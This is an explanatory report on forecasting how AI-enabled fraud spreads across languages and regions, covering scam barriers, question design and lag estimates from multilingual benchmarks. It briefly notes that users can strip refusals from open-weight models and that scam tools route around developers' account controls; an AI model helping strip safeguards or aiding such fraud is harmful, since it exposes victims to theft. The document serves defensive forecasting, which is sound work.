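# Forecasting how fast misuse capabilities spread across languages and regions

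## What protects one language or market before another

A new method of AI-enabled fraud often works first in English, or in one large market, and only later against people who speak another language or bank under other rules. This delay protects those people by accident, and its length depends on what is holding the criminals back.

In South Africa, a fake message from a bank or courier now comes in correct English, with the real logo and the recipient's name. The same senders would struggle to hold a five-minute phone call in Tshivenda, one of the country's official languages, according to Gibson (2026) in *What scammers still can't fake in isiZulu*. Gibson's main source works for KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, and the phone call is advice rather than an experiment. Firmer support comes from AfroBench, a benchmark that scores models on a fixed set of tasks in 64 African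 languages. On most of these tasks, leading models performed very differently in African languages and in English. But the scores measure general ability, and a model that fails an exam in a language may still write a good enough scam text in it.

A misuse capability is something an AI system can do that materially helps a person commit fraud, intrusion or another serious harm. The protective gap is the time between when a misuse capability works in the first language or market and when it works in another. The exposure gap is the time during which it works in a language but safeguards there do not yet work well. Suppose a voice-cloning scam works in English in January 2025 and in Hungarian in January 2027, and Hungarian banks and phone companies can reliably stop it only from July 2028. Hungarian speakers have a protective gap of 24 months, followed by an exposure gap of 18 months.

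### The barriers

Model fluency is the barrier that victims notice, because bad grammar gives a scam away. Iceland lost this protection several years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google Translate had handled Icelandic since 2009, but for years it made obvious errors, such as translating the Icelandic word for "youth" as "Youtube". Experts told Insurance Journal (2019) that translation apps became good enough only around 2018. In 2019 Landsbankinn, a large commercial bank, counted about six times as many cases of online fraud as the year before. Police put losses to foreign scammers at $13 million over twelve months, though only about 400,000 people speak Icelandic.

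Chatbots have since made this kind of writing easy in many more languages. CSIS's *Cyber Scamming Goes Global* describes how people with only a basic grasp of technology can now write convincing messages in several languages. In Khaleej Times (2025), an executive of the email security company Proofpoint argues that Arabic no longer deters fraudsters as it did a few years ago, but adds that most of the email fraud the company tracks is still in English.

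The need to know local institutions and brands also protects a market, because correct grammar is of little use to a scammer who doesn't know which bank the victim uses or how the local police behave. Some groups put a lot of effort into overcoming this barrier. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) describes a replica of a Brazilian police station, with uniforms and signs, that police seized in Eswatini. Scammers used it to make video calls as Brazil's Federal Police and persuade people to transfer money for "safekeeping".

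Much of the local knowledge that scammers use is cheap. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a survey of scam centres around the world, describes a database of 100,000 German phone numbers on sale for as little as €5. Criminals reportedly search such lists for old-fashioned names like Sieglinde and Hubert, because people with those names are likely to be elderly. Language models may also supply cultural knowledge. NCSC New Zealand's *The use of AI to target regional culturally significant language groups* warns that the models give outsiders access to a community's customs and norms as well as its language.

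Fraud groups also have to get the money out of the country. Iceland's government had limited transfers abroad since the financial crisis, and it lifted the limits only months before translation became good. Because the two changes came so close together, the sixfold rise in fraud can't be attributed to translation alone. Elsewhere, criminals usually move the money through a mule account, a local person's bank account or e-wallet that receives stolen money and passes it on. Amerhauser and Goodwin report a man in Türkiye who rented out an account for about $180, and people in Thailand who sell access to theirs for $15 to $50. At those prices, a national banking system is a weak barrier once a group has recruiters in the country, but it still affects how criminals operate. Nigerian fraud groups are drawn to South Africa partly because PayPal works there but not in Nigeria. Where people pay by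 phone, criminals target their phone accounts. Of the 36 African countries that answered a police survey for INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), 97 per cent reported mobile-money fraud.

Fraud groups can recruit local accomplices for the fluency their software lacks, as well as for bank accounts. Amerhauser and Goodwin found that scam centres have recruited speakers of Slovak, Hungarian, Korean and Thai, and one job advertisement in Russian asked for workers in 12 languages. Turkish groups recruit people who have lived in Germany. Much of this labour is forced. Traffickers have lured more than 300,000 people into compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, and RUSI's *Trafficking into Forced Criminality* notes that most recruits there have to target people from their own countries, while Filipinos are in demand for their English. A language whose speakers are poor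 and looking for work abroad may therefore lose its protection years before any model works well in it. Gibson's source concedes this for southern Africa, where a scam centre that employs native isiZulu speakers would pass any language test.

Finally, protection depends on who may use the model. People can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can refuse requests, shut accounts or, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, admit chosen users first. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. Users can train the refusals out of it, and the developer cannot recall it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists this sort of rapid proliferation among the reasons safeguards on powerful models might fail. The difference matters for fraud because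 commercial models generally produce more persuasive and credible messages, while the naturalness of open models' messages varies more, according to research reviewed in *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI-written phishing.

But scam workers can also use closed models through other companies' products. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examined software used by workers in scam compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines, including the source code of some of the tools. One product, KT Smart Translation, plugs into 14 social media platforms and offers four translation services built on language models, in over 100 languages. Companies in this trade have built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into their products, so a scam worker needs no account with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The number of languages offered doesn't measure how good the translation is in any one of them, such as Tigrinya or Khmer.

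A scam that needs fluent language, local knowledge and a way to move money arrives only when the last of these becomes available. Fluency can come from either a usable model or a usable workforce, so it is available as soon as one of them is. A forecast based only on translation quality can therefore be too early for a country with tight controls on money transfers, or too late for one whose emigrants already work in scam centres.

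### Kits, services and the adoption curve

Few criminals build their own tools. Phishing means tricking people with false messages into giving away passwords or money. Criminals can buy a phishing kit, a bundle of ready-made web pages and scripts that imitates a real login page and collects whatever the victim types. The buyer does not need to speak the victim's language. According to a Proofpoint researcher in The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Over 80% of global scam emails targeted Japan in May* (2025), most scams aimed at Japan in 2025 used a Chinese-language tool.

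Crimeware-as-a-service vendors rent or sell ready-made crime tools to other criminals, with updates and support. Beginners can buy scripts, fake investment sites and software for keeping track of victims. A developer who adds another language or bank to a rented tool can deliver the addition to every customer in the next update. Hundreds of gangs that might have reached a market slowly on their own can then all start targeting it in the same month.

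The share of eventual users who have adopted a new method tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. The usual formula is the logistic curve, s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where s is the share at time t, m is the date at which half have adopted, and k sets the steepness. The share goes from 10 to 90 per cent in about 4.4/k, so doubling k halves the time a country has between early cases and widespread use. "Arrival" can refer to different points on the curve, such as the first Icelandic scam email or the year in which fraud cases rose sixfold, and a warning timed to one may be useless for the other.

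### Misuse with and without a language gap

Language matters most in crimes that consist of talking to someone. Phishing needs only a few good sentences, while voice impersonation needs speech in the right accent, produced fast enough to answer questions. Romance and investment fraud need whole conversations. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports that Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar, had four days to make each victim fall in love. A clumsy phrase has many more chances to expose a scammer in four days of chat than in one text message. It is reasonable to expect a language to lose its protection against phishing first and against live voice calls or long courtships later, so a single estimate of the protective gap for "fraud in Hungarian" would hide these differences.

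Language offers almost no protection against attacks that exploit software flaws. A router with a known weakness has the same weakness in Nairobi, Oslo and Lima, and the same code breaks into it in all three cities. Any difference in protection between markets must come from something else, such as limits on who may use the model that finds the flaw.

Countries differ in how well they can defend themselves. In 2025 the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for security problems, identified more than 6,000 exploitable vulnerabilities across Africa, many of them in old routers and unpatched network software. According to INTERPOL, these weaknesses were publicly known and easy to exploit. Attackers can find them automatically, with tools that scan tens of thousands of systems a second. South Africa had 43.6 per cent of the detections, Kenya 11.9 and Nigeria 9.1, but these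 countries also have the most internet users, so a larger share does not necessarily mean weaker security. Countries also differ in how quickly organisations must report an incident. Ghana requires a report within 24 hours, while Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Mauritius allow 72. INTERPOL found no such deadline elsewhere on the continent.

Many attacks combine steps that depend on language with steps that don't. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment, usually begin with phishing. A language barrier can slow down the phishing, but it doesn't protect an organisation whose internet-facing server has an unpatched flaw.

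### Why a gap helps only those who prepare

People whose language has shielded them from scams can be less prepared for them than people who have lived with constant low-level fraud. Morten Tandle, who directs a Norwegian organisation that coordinates security responses among large Nordic companies, told Insurance Journal that people elsewhere learn caution because someone around them has lost money. Icelanders did not have that experience until the scams arrived all at once. CERT NZ makes the same argument about speakers of te reo Māori, Samoan and other languages of the region, who have rarely seen high-quality malicious content in their own language and may be more susceptible to it.

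An experiment in a Melanesian country lends this some support. Spero, Seow and colleagues (2025), in *Language as Lure*, sent 2,000 government employees one simulated phishing email a month for four months. Each email had an English and a local-language version, and all the participants were fluent in both, as University of Auckland's *Phishers target community-minded Pasifika with AI ‘help scams’* (2025) explains. When an email made a personal request for help, the local-language version drew more clicks. The researchers suggest several causes, among them a cultural emphasis on helping and the way emotion affects reasoning in a foreign language. The experiment did not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity with local-language scams, so it shows that the home language can make people more susceptible to phishing, but not why.

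Some preparation is inexpensive and needs no AI. In 2019, experts advised Icelanders to answer any request for money through a different channel, such as a phone call, and that advice would have been just as sound in 2017. The language barrier that kept criminals out also hinders other kinds of preparation. Spero and colleagues point out that mail filters are likely to be less effective in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training models. Police can also struggle with the languages criminals use. Investigators in an Eswatini gambling case needed outside help to interpret seized files in Chinese and Portuguese, according to Focus Gaming News' *Authorities trace Eswatini gambling operation to alleged international scam syndicate*.

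*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) has the best numbers on defensive tools. It compares three models from that period as phishing detectors in four languages. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of legitimate emails in English, 17.1 per cent in Chinese, 24.7 per cent in Hindi and 30.6 per cent in Bangla. GPT-4o's rate rose much less, from 10.0 per cent in English to 12.9 per cent in Bangla. None of the three missed more phishing in the other languages than in English. However, the published percentages are consistent with a test set of only nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones per language, so the catch rates are weak evidence. The false-alarm rates are stronger evidence, since Claude Sonnet 4 flagged about 52 of 170 harmless emails in Bangla, against 4 of 170 in English. Roughly six out of every seven Bangla emails it flagged were harmless. An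 office that installed such a filter would probably switch it off within a week, leaving staff to judge each message themselves.

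## Defining the event to forecast

If a bank in Budapest asks "When will AI voice scams reach us?", nobody will be able to say later whether the answer was right, because "reach" could mean anything from the first cloned Hungarian voice to the first year of heavy losses. Even simpler events have caused disputes. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made of cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the deadline it was unclear what counted as "regularly" selling, or even as a "restaurant", and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

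### Writing a question that can be scored

Forecasting websites have worked on this problem for years. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test": could someone who sees the future say definitively whether the event happened? To pass it, a question about a protective gap needs a named capability, a starting event, an arrival event, a threshold, a data source and a closing date. They fit together like this:

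> By [closing date], will [data source] show at least [threshold] cases of [arrival event] involving [capability] in [language or market]? The gap starts at [starting event].

The bank can rebuild its question one piece at a time. (The details below are invented.)

The definition starts with the capability. "AI voice scams" could mean recorded messages, live calls in a cloned voice, or human callers reading AI-written scripts. The bank is worried about live calls, so its forecast question covers calls in which software speaks Hungarian in a copy of a real person's voice and answers the listener's questions.

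The arrival event is someone in Hungary sending money because of such a call. This definition excludes journalists' demonstrations, calls where the victim hangs up, and Hungarian speakers in Slovakia and Romania. Excluding those speakers makes sense for a bank with customers only in Hungary, but not for a study of the language.

A single case could be a fluke, so the bank sets the threshold at 25 cases in a calendar quarter. Hungary has about 9.5 million people, so that is roughly 2.6 cases per million. The same rate would mean one case in Iceland and about 180 in the United Kingdom, so using a fixed count for all three would make small countries look safer than they are. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a template that makes the comparison group explicit: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is who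 is at risk, O is what exposes them, R is the harm and T is the period. Ideally O would be receiving a scam call, but nobody counts the calls. The bank can calculate cases per million residents instead, though this is a cruder measure. Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem with deepfake investment scams in the United States, where they could not tell whether losses were rising faster than attempts.

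The starting event has to meet the same definition as the event being forecast, but in another language. The bank chooses the first quarter in which British police record about 180 successful calls in English. It should not assume that English always comes first. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three popular models in 12 languages and found that they understood several Romance languages better than English. If the starting event has not happened yet either, the gap depends on two unknown dates, and each needs its own forecast.

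Many forecasting questions fail because of their data source. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote 1,499 forecasting questions, and an expert later checked 100 of them by hand. Three had no valid answer because the data were unavailable. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8 per cent of its questions. The risk is greater for AI-enabled crime, because police may record a crime without recording that AI was used. The FBI's internet crime report had no dedicated section on AI until the 2025 edition, in which about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud mentioned AI. A forecaster who treated the missing figures for 2024 as zero would have seen a sharp rise in AI fraud in 2025 that was partly due to the change in reporting.

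The bank therefore has to check whether the Hungarian police count cloned-voice calls separately. If they don't, the bank can ask other banks to start a joint register before the question opens. It also has to decide whether to forecast all the crimes or only the recorded ones, a distinction on a Metaculus checklist. Research cited by Mengesha and colleagues suggests that only 4.8 per cent of American victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. If Hungarians reported cloned-voice calls at the same rate, 25 recorded cases would mean about 500 crimes.

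Finally, forecasting should close before the answer becomes known. Good Judgment Open's *Will the total monetary value of victim losses* (2022) asked whether losses reported to the FBI for 2022 would reach $9.0 billion. Forecasting stopped at the end of that year, and the answer was due in a report the following spring. (The figure was $10.3 billion.) The bank's finished question reads:

> Will Hungarian police figures show at least 25 voice-cloning cases in any single calendar quarter of 2027 or 2028? A case counts if a person in Hungary sent money because of a live phone call in which software spoke Hungarian in a copy of a real person's voice. Forecasts close on 31 December 2028, and the figures must be published by 30 June 2029. If the police publish no such figures, the banks' joint register will be used instead. If that is missing too, the question is void.

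If the question weren't voided, a missing report would count as a "no", and the bank would treat missing data as a lack of crime. Asking the same question with several end dates shows how the probability builds up over time.

A detailed definition can still make the outcome depend on how an event is reported. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) listed 19 countries, 12 kinds of infrastructure and several measures of disruption, such as a two-hour outage or losses above $1 million. It also required substantial AI involvement, but a credible report that called the attack "AI-enabled" or something similar was enough to establish this. Forecasters therefore had to predict what investigators would notice and say, as well as what attackers would do. The 67 forecasters' final estimate of the probability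 was 4 per cent, and the event did not happen.

Publishing a question also has risks. Metaculus avoids questions that reveal dangerous information and tries to avoid forecasts that could change their own outcome. A public forecast of which bank is least ready for cloned voices would help criminals. If a forecast leads banks to act in time, the 25 cases may never occur and the forecast will look wrong. The bank should record what it did in response, so that it doesn't mistake a "no" for proof that the forecast was wrong.

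### Five dates for the same arrival

The bank dated arrival by successful thefts, but it could have used a different event. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to its damage into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its example is spear phishing, or phishing tailored to a chosen target. A criminal uses a widely available model to write the messages (use), obtains an arms manufacturer's secrets (initial harm) and sells them to a foreign state, which copies a weapon (impact). For fraud, these stages correspond to five dates. The dates in this table are invented, but they keep the 24-month gap from the earlier Hungarian example.

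| Stage | English | Hungarian | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability exists (development) | January 2024 | January 2025 | 12 |
| Criminals can get it (diffusion) | July 2024 | October 2025 | 15 |
| They use it (use) | October 2024 | July 2026 | 21 |
| It succeeds (initial harm) | January 2025 | January 2027 | 24 |
| It causes loss at scale (impact) | January 2026 | April 2028 | 27 |

Hungarian speakers have 12 to 27 months of protection, depending on which stage is compared. Comparing different stages gives meaningless numbers, such as 51 months from the first English ability to large Hungarian losses, or minus 12 months from large English losses to the first Hungarian ability. This mistake is easy to make because news reports of English scams tend to describe losses, while research on smaller languages tends to describe what models can do. The gap also doesn't have to grow from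 stage to stage as it does here. Gangs that have already practised on English speakers may take much less time to get from first use to large losses in Hungarian.

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, explain why an ability can go unused for years. Criminals have to know about it and believe it will help them, then turn it into something they can operate, and then find the return high enough to keep using it. By 2019, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in video in real time, had existed for three years, but no one had made it into an easy-to-use product. By contrast, researchers had been able to generate good fake photographs of faces for well over a year when websites appeared that let anyone make them instantly. Scammers already needed pictures for fake accounts, so they could use the new faces without changing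 anything else about how they worked.

Ovadya and Whittlestone call this progression an "access ratchet", because access to a technology can widen but generally can't narrow again. Once a method is easy to use and has proved profitable, it is much harder to stop. A forecast of the early stages is therefore more useful than a forecast of losses to people who can still slow the spread, such as model developers. Even so, criminals may drop a method that banks detect easily, which is another reason to require 25 cases in a quarter instead of one.

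The right stage to forecast depends on what the forecast is for. Bernardi and colleagues match each stage to the measures that can still interrupt it. A bank planning staff training needs the date of first use, because the training has to be in place before the calls succeed. A government setting up a compensation scheme needs it ready only by the time losses become large, so it can forecast that date instead.

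The way an event is defined can change how a forecast resolves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count because the models had already been released. A question about restrictions on access would have resolved "yes" within days.

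The evidence also differs from stage to stage. Researchers can test an ability without waiting for a crime. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) graded how much models' answers would help a criminal, and found that 88.5 per cent of the answers gave little that someone could act on. The testers made little effort to get around the models' safeguards, so determined criminals might do better. A test like this also can't show whether anyone is using the ability.

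For the later stages, forecasters depend on records. Before a case enters a public database of AI incidents, someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and then the database has to include it. Mengesha and colleagues note that cases with English-speaking victims are more likely to complete these steps. This distorts the recorded gap between languages. If English cases take two months to appear in the records and Hungarian cases take eight, the recorded gap is six months longer than the real one. A bank that trusts the records will then believe its Hungarian-speaking customers are still protected when they aren't.

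### The attacker's, the tool's and the victim's language

"It works in Hungarian" can refer to the language the attacker writes in, the one the tool works in or the one the victim reads or hears, and these can differ. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a 2025 case in which a group that probably operated from Cambodia offered people high salaries for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. The scammers worked in Chinese and used ChatGPT to translate victims' messages into Chinese and their own replies into English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German or Haitian Creole.

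For Rwandan victims, the date to forecast is when a model can write good Kinyarwanda. A Rwandan gang that wants to defraud Americans needs the model only to understand Kinyarwanda, which probably comes sooner. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a benchmark of vocabulary in many languages, found that models score higher at understanding words than at producing them. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five recent models the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores averaged only 0.077 lower in the other languages.

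Language models have a much larger gap between understanding and writing in Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland with six written varieties. In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate German into Sutsilvan, the smallest variety. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, the output scored 10.0 against the Sutsilvan version and 27.2 against the version in Rumantsch Grischun, the variety that officials use, so the model was largely writing the wrong variety. It translated Sutsilvan into German well, scoring 89.8 out of 100 on a different measure of quality. A Sutsilvan speaker could therefore have used the model to defraud Germans, even though a German could not have used it to pass as a Sutsilvan speaker.

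Vamvas and colleagues then trained a small translation model, which scored 40.5 in Sutsilvan, compared with 17.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general model. Anyone who tested popular chatbots to determine when the ability first appeared would have missed the smaller model. The AI-generated translations for all the team's large training experiments cost about $2,400. But the researchers also had 140 million tokens (words or parts of words) of real Romansh text, and many small languages have nothing comparable.

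A tool's interface language limits who can operate it. The Chinese-language phishing tool behind most scams aimed at Japan in 2025 already worked on Japanese victims, but a gang that can't read Chinese would struggle with its menus. Translating the menus into Russian could bring in many more attackers without improving the Japanese phishing pages.

Scammers can target people who read more than one language in whichever of those languages is least protected. Nearly all Romansh speakers also read German, for example, so a scammer can write to them in German. The bank's question specifies that the software speaks Hungarian, which is the victim's language, and leaves the other two open. That suits a bank, because its customers lose the same amount whatever language the gang members speak to each other.

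### How lags combine

Along a single route, lags add up if each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose it takes 8 months for a model to speak fluent Hungarian, 3 more for a vendor to build it into a calling tool, and 4 more for gangs to recruit people with Hungarian bank accounts. The scam arrives after 15 months. If the gangs can recruit while they wait for the tool, it arrives after 11. When the steps follow one another, their average lengths add up to the average total. But if the steps are independent, adding up a pessimistic estimate for each one usually gives a total that is too pessimistic. When each step has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding its estimate, the total usually has a much smaller chance of exceeding the sum of the three estimates.

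Separate routes compete, and the earliest one to succeed sets the date. Imagine that a language barrier has a 0.9 chance of surviving the next 12 months against hired local speakers, 0.7 against translated kits and 0.6 against AI fluency. If the routes are independent, the chance that it survives all three is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378.

So the barrier has a 62 per cent chance of falling within the year, even though each route alone would probably not bring it down. A forecaster who considered only AI, the most dangerous route, would have put the chance at 40 per cent.

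Real routes are seldom independent. Suppose they all depend on whether Hungary tightens its controls on money transfers, which has a 50% chance of happening. With tight controls, the barrier's chances of surviving each of the three routes are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, so it survives all three with probability 0.72. With loose controls, the chances are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the probability falls to 0.16. Each route has the same average as before, but the overall chance of survival is now (0.72 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.44. When routes tend to succeed or fail together, the barrier is more likely to survive than multiplying the averages suggests, though its chance of survival can never exceed 0.6, the figure for AI alone.

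Routes can also replace one another. If police close the compounds where hired speakers work, the gangs may spend the money on AI instead. The barrier then falls more often, because one route tends to open when another closes. In the extreme case where no two routes ever succeed in the same year, their chances of success add up to 0.8 (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4), and the barrier survives with probability 0.2. A forecaster who doesn't know how the routes are related can say only that the barrier's probability of surviving is between 0.2 and 0.6.

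Which routes belong in the calculation depends on how the question is worded. The bank's question is about software, so hired Hungarian speakers don't count towards it. For a researcher who studies AI, leaving them out avoids what *Best practices for question writing* calls a "trivial pathway", in which an unrelated cause settles the answer. But customers can lose their savings to a human caller just as easily, so the bank should ask a second question that covers live phone scams of any kind and use the answer to decide how soon its customers need help.

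## Measuring lags between languages from benchmark histories

The first of the five stages between an AI ability and the losses it causes is the easiest to date. Researchers give each new model the same test in English and in another language, then measure the language lag, which is the time models take to reach a level in the second language that they had already reached in English. This lag is only part of the protective gap for the bank in Budapest.

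### From scores to months

Most published comparisons are vertical: they give the difference in score on the same date. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 29 points lower in Yoruba than in English on a science test, which doesn't tell anyone when Yoruba will catch up. The horizontal gap is the distance in time between two performance curves at the same score. To measure it:

1. Pick a score that English reached on a known date.
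2. For the other language, put the models in order of release and keep track of the best score so far.
3. Find the first date on which that best score reaches the chosen one, and subtract the English date.
4. If it hasn't got there yet, record the lag as longer than the time that has passed.

The second step should include every developer's models, because the best model in English may not be the best elsewhere. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, five models ranked differently by English score than by how much their scores dropped in other languages.

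The fourth step deals with censoring, which means knowing only that an event had not happened by a certain date, or that it happened between two dates. Censored languages have no lag to put in the table, but they are the slow ones, so leaving them out makes the average lag too short.

Many languages have scores from only one date. A forecaster can still estimate the lag by assuming a shape for the two curves. The usual choice is the same logistic curve that describes the adoption of new methods, with s now standing for the test score at time t, m for the date at which a language reaches 50 per cent, and k for the growth rate. The logit of a score, ln(s / (1 − s)), turns this curve into a straight line:

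logit(s) = k(t − m)

Subtracting one language's line from the other's on the same date removes t and leaves k times the time between the two midpoints. If both languages have the same k, the curves are that far apart at every score, so

lag = (logit of English score − logit of other score) / k.

Suppose the score is 90 per cent in English and 80 per cent in the other language, and k is 1 per year. The logits are 2.20 and 1.39, so the lag is 0.81 years, or about 9.7 months. Scores of 55 and 45 per cent are also ten points apart, but the lag is only 4.8 months, because scores rise faster near the middle of the scale than near the top.

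The formula can estimate lags from scores taken on a single date, such as those in *LAG-MMLU* (2025). OpenAI's o1 answered exam questions correctly 92.8 per cent of the time in English, 88.8 per cent in Latvian and 70.8 per cent in Giriama, a Kenyan language that nobody had benchmarked before. With k = 1, Latvian is about 6 months behind English and Giriama about 20. With k = 2, the lags are about 3 and 10 months. The order of the languages is more reliable than the number of months, which depends on k.

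### A worked example with five African languages

For OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), researchers translated ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, into five African languages. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the dates on which OpenAI released each model to developers or the public:

| Model | Released | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic | Northern Sotho | Yoruba |
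|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 March 2023 | 80.3 | 62.1 | 26.1 | 6.1 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 94.8 | 86.5 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 | 65.8 |

(The card's text attributes the rise from 6.1 to 71.4 to Hausa, but in its table those scores belong to Amharic. The original also includes GPT-4o mini, a smaller and later model that never set a record.)

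GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 per cent in English, and GPT-4 passed that score in Swahili 13 days later. Even GPT-4o fell short of it in the other four languages, so their lags were longer than 14.4 months. Averaging only the completed lags would put African languages just 13 days behind English, an underestimate because it leaves out the four that had not caught up.

Thirteen days is a poor estimate of the lag even for Swahili. An older model that isn't in the table may have reached 80.3 per cent in English, so the true lag could be much longer. The short interval also reflects OpenAI's release schedule, since it released a small model and a large one in the same month. And with about 520 questions per language, Swahili's 3.2-point margin above the mark has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so Swahili may not have passed the mark.

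A lower mark produces the other kind of censoring. The four slower languages all reached 60 per cent at some point between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI and its competitors released other models during those 14 months, and any of those models might have been the first to reach 60 per cent in one or more of these languages.

The formula can estimate Yoruba's lag, for which counting gives only a minimum. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the logit of the English score rose from 1.41 to 2.90, which makes k about 1.25 per year. GPT-4o's Yoruba score has a logit of 0.65, so the lag is (2.90 − 0.65) / 1.25, or about 22 months.

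All these results depend on the date attached to GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI updated the model several times and doesn't say in the card which version it tested. There are at least three reasonable choices:

| Date used for the English score | Swahili lag, counted | Yoruba lag, counted | Yoruba lag, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5) | 3.4 months | over 17.4 months | 26 months |
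| 1 March 2023 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.4 months | over 14.4 months | 22 months |
| 25 January 2024 (a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) | −10.4 months | over 3.6 months | 5 months |

In the last row, Swahili reaches the mark before English, which suggests that the English date is too late. A misuse forecast should use the first date on which the public could use a model with the ability. If only a later version has a test score, using the earlier version's release date is a guess, and the forecaster should show the result under both release dates.

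The formula also assumes that the two languages improve at the same rate. ARC-Easy's questions usually offer four answers, so guessing scores about 25 per cent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 27.3 per cent in Yoruba was barely above that. Its 6.1 per cent in Amharic was far below it, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Replacing each score s with (s − 0.25) / 0.75 removes the effect of guessing. After this correction, k is about 1.3 in English and 3.0 in Yoruba. If Yoruba really was improving that much faster, the two curves were converging and the 22-month estimate is too long for the higher scores.

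*IrokoBench* (2024), another set of tests in African languages, avoids the problem with dates by naming the exact version of each model. On one of its tests, the 25 January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 72.0 in English. The 9 April version of GPT-4 Turbo passed that score in Swahili two and a half months later, with 74.4. None of the other 15 African languages had reached 72.0 by the 6 August version of GPT-4o. That version scored 70.2 in Xhosa and only 33.6 in Ewe, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored slightly higher. The formula can't give a usable lag for a language like Ewe, because dividing by a growth rate of zero makes the lag infinite.

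### Where the newest models stand

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* is a live page that compares the company's current models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each score is a percentage of the same model's score in English. The older scores in this table come from two earlier versions of the page:

| Model | Version of the exam | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | MMLU, professional translation | 89.3 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
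| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | MMLU, professional translation | 94.2 | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | MMLU, professional translation | 96.8 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MMLU, professional translation | 92.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Global-MMLU | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Anthropic changed how it tests its models across languages in the 15 months between Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.2, so the size of the real improvement in Yoruba is unknown. The reported Yoruba score rose from 80.3 to 98.5 per cent of the English score. The older scores in *Multilingual support* come from questions that professionals translated into 14 languages, and the new ones come from Global-MMLU, which covers 42. Anthropic now also runs its models at their highest effort setting and leaves out questions that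 went unanswered or that safety filters blocked. Running an older model, such as Opus 4.1, on Global-MMLU would show how much of the rise comes from the new test.

The series also has an earlier break. For its 2025 table, Anthropic apparently tested Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, and Sonnet 3.5 without it. This difference may explain part of the rise in the Yoruba score from 64.9 to 76.7.

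Scores given as a percentage of English also can't go into the formula unless the English score is known, and Anthropic leaves it out. A Yoruba score of 80.3 per cent of English could mean about 72 against an English score of 90, or about 76 against 95. With k = 1, the first pair gives a lag of 15 months and the second 21.

Comparisons within one version of the exam are more reliable, and in both versions the small Haiku models' scores drop far more in Yoruba than the large models' scores do. Dating an ability by the best model available gives the earliest possible arrival. A gang that runs thousands of chats at once may use a cheaper model, and would then wait longer for good Yoruba.

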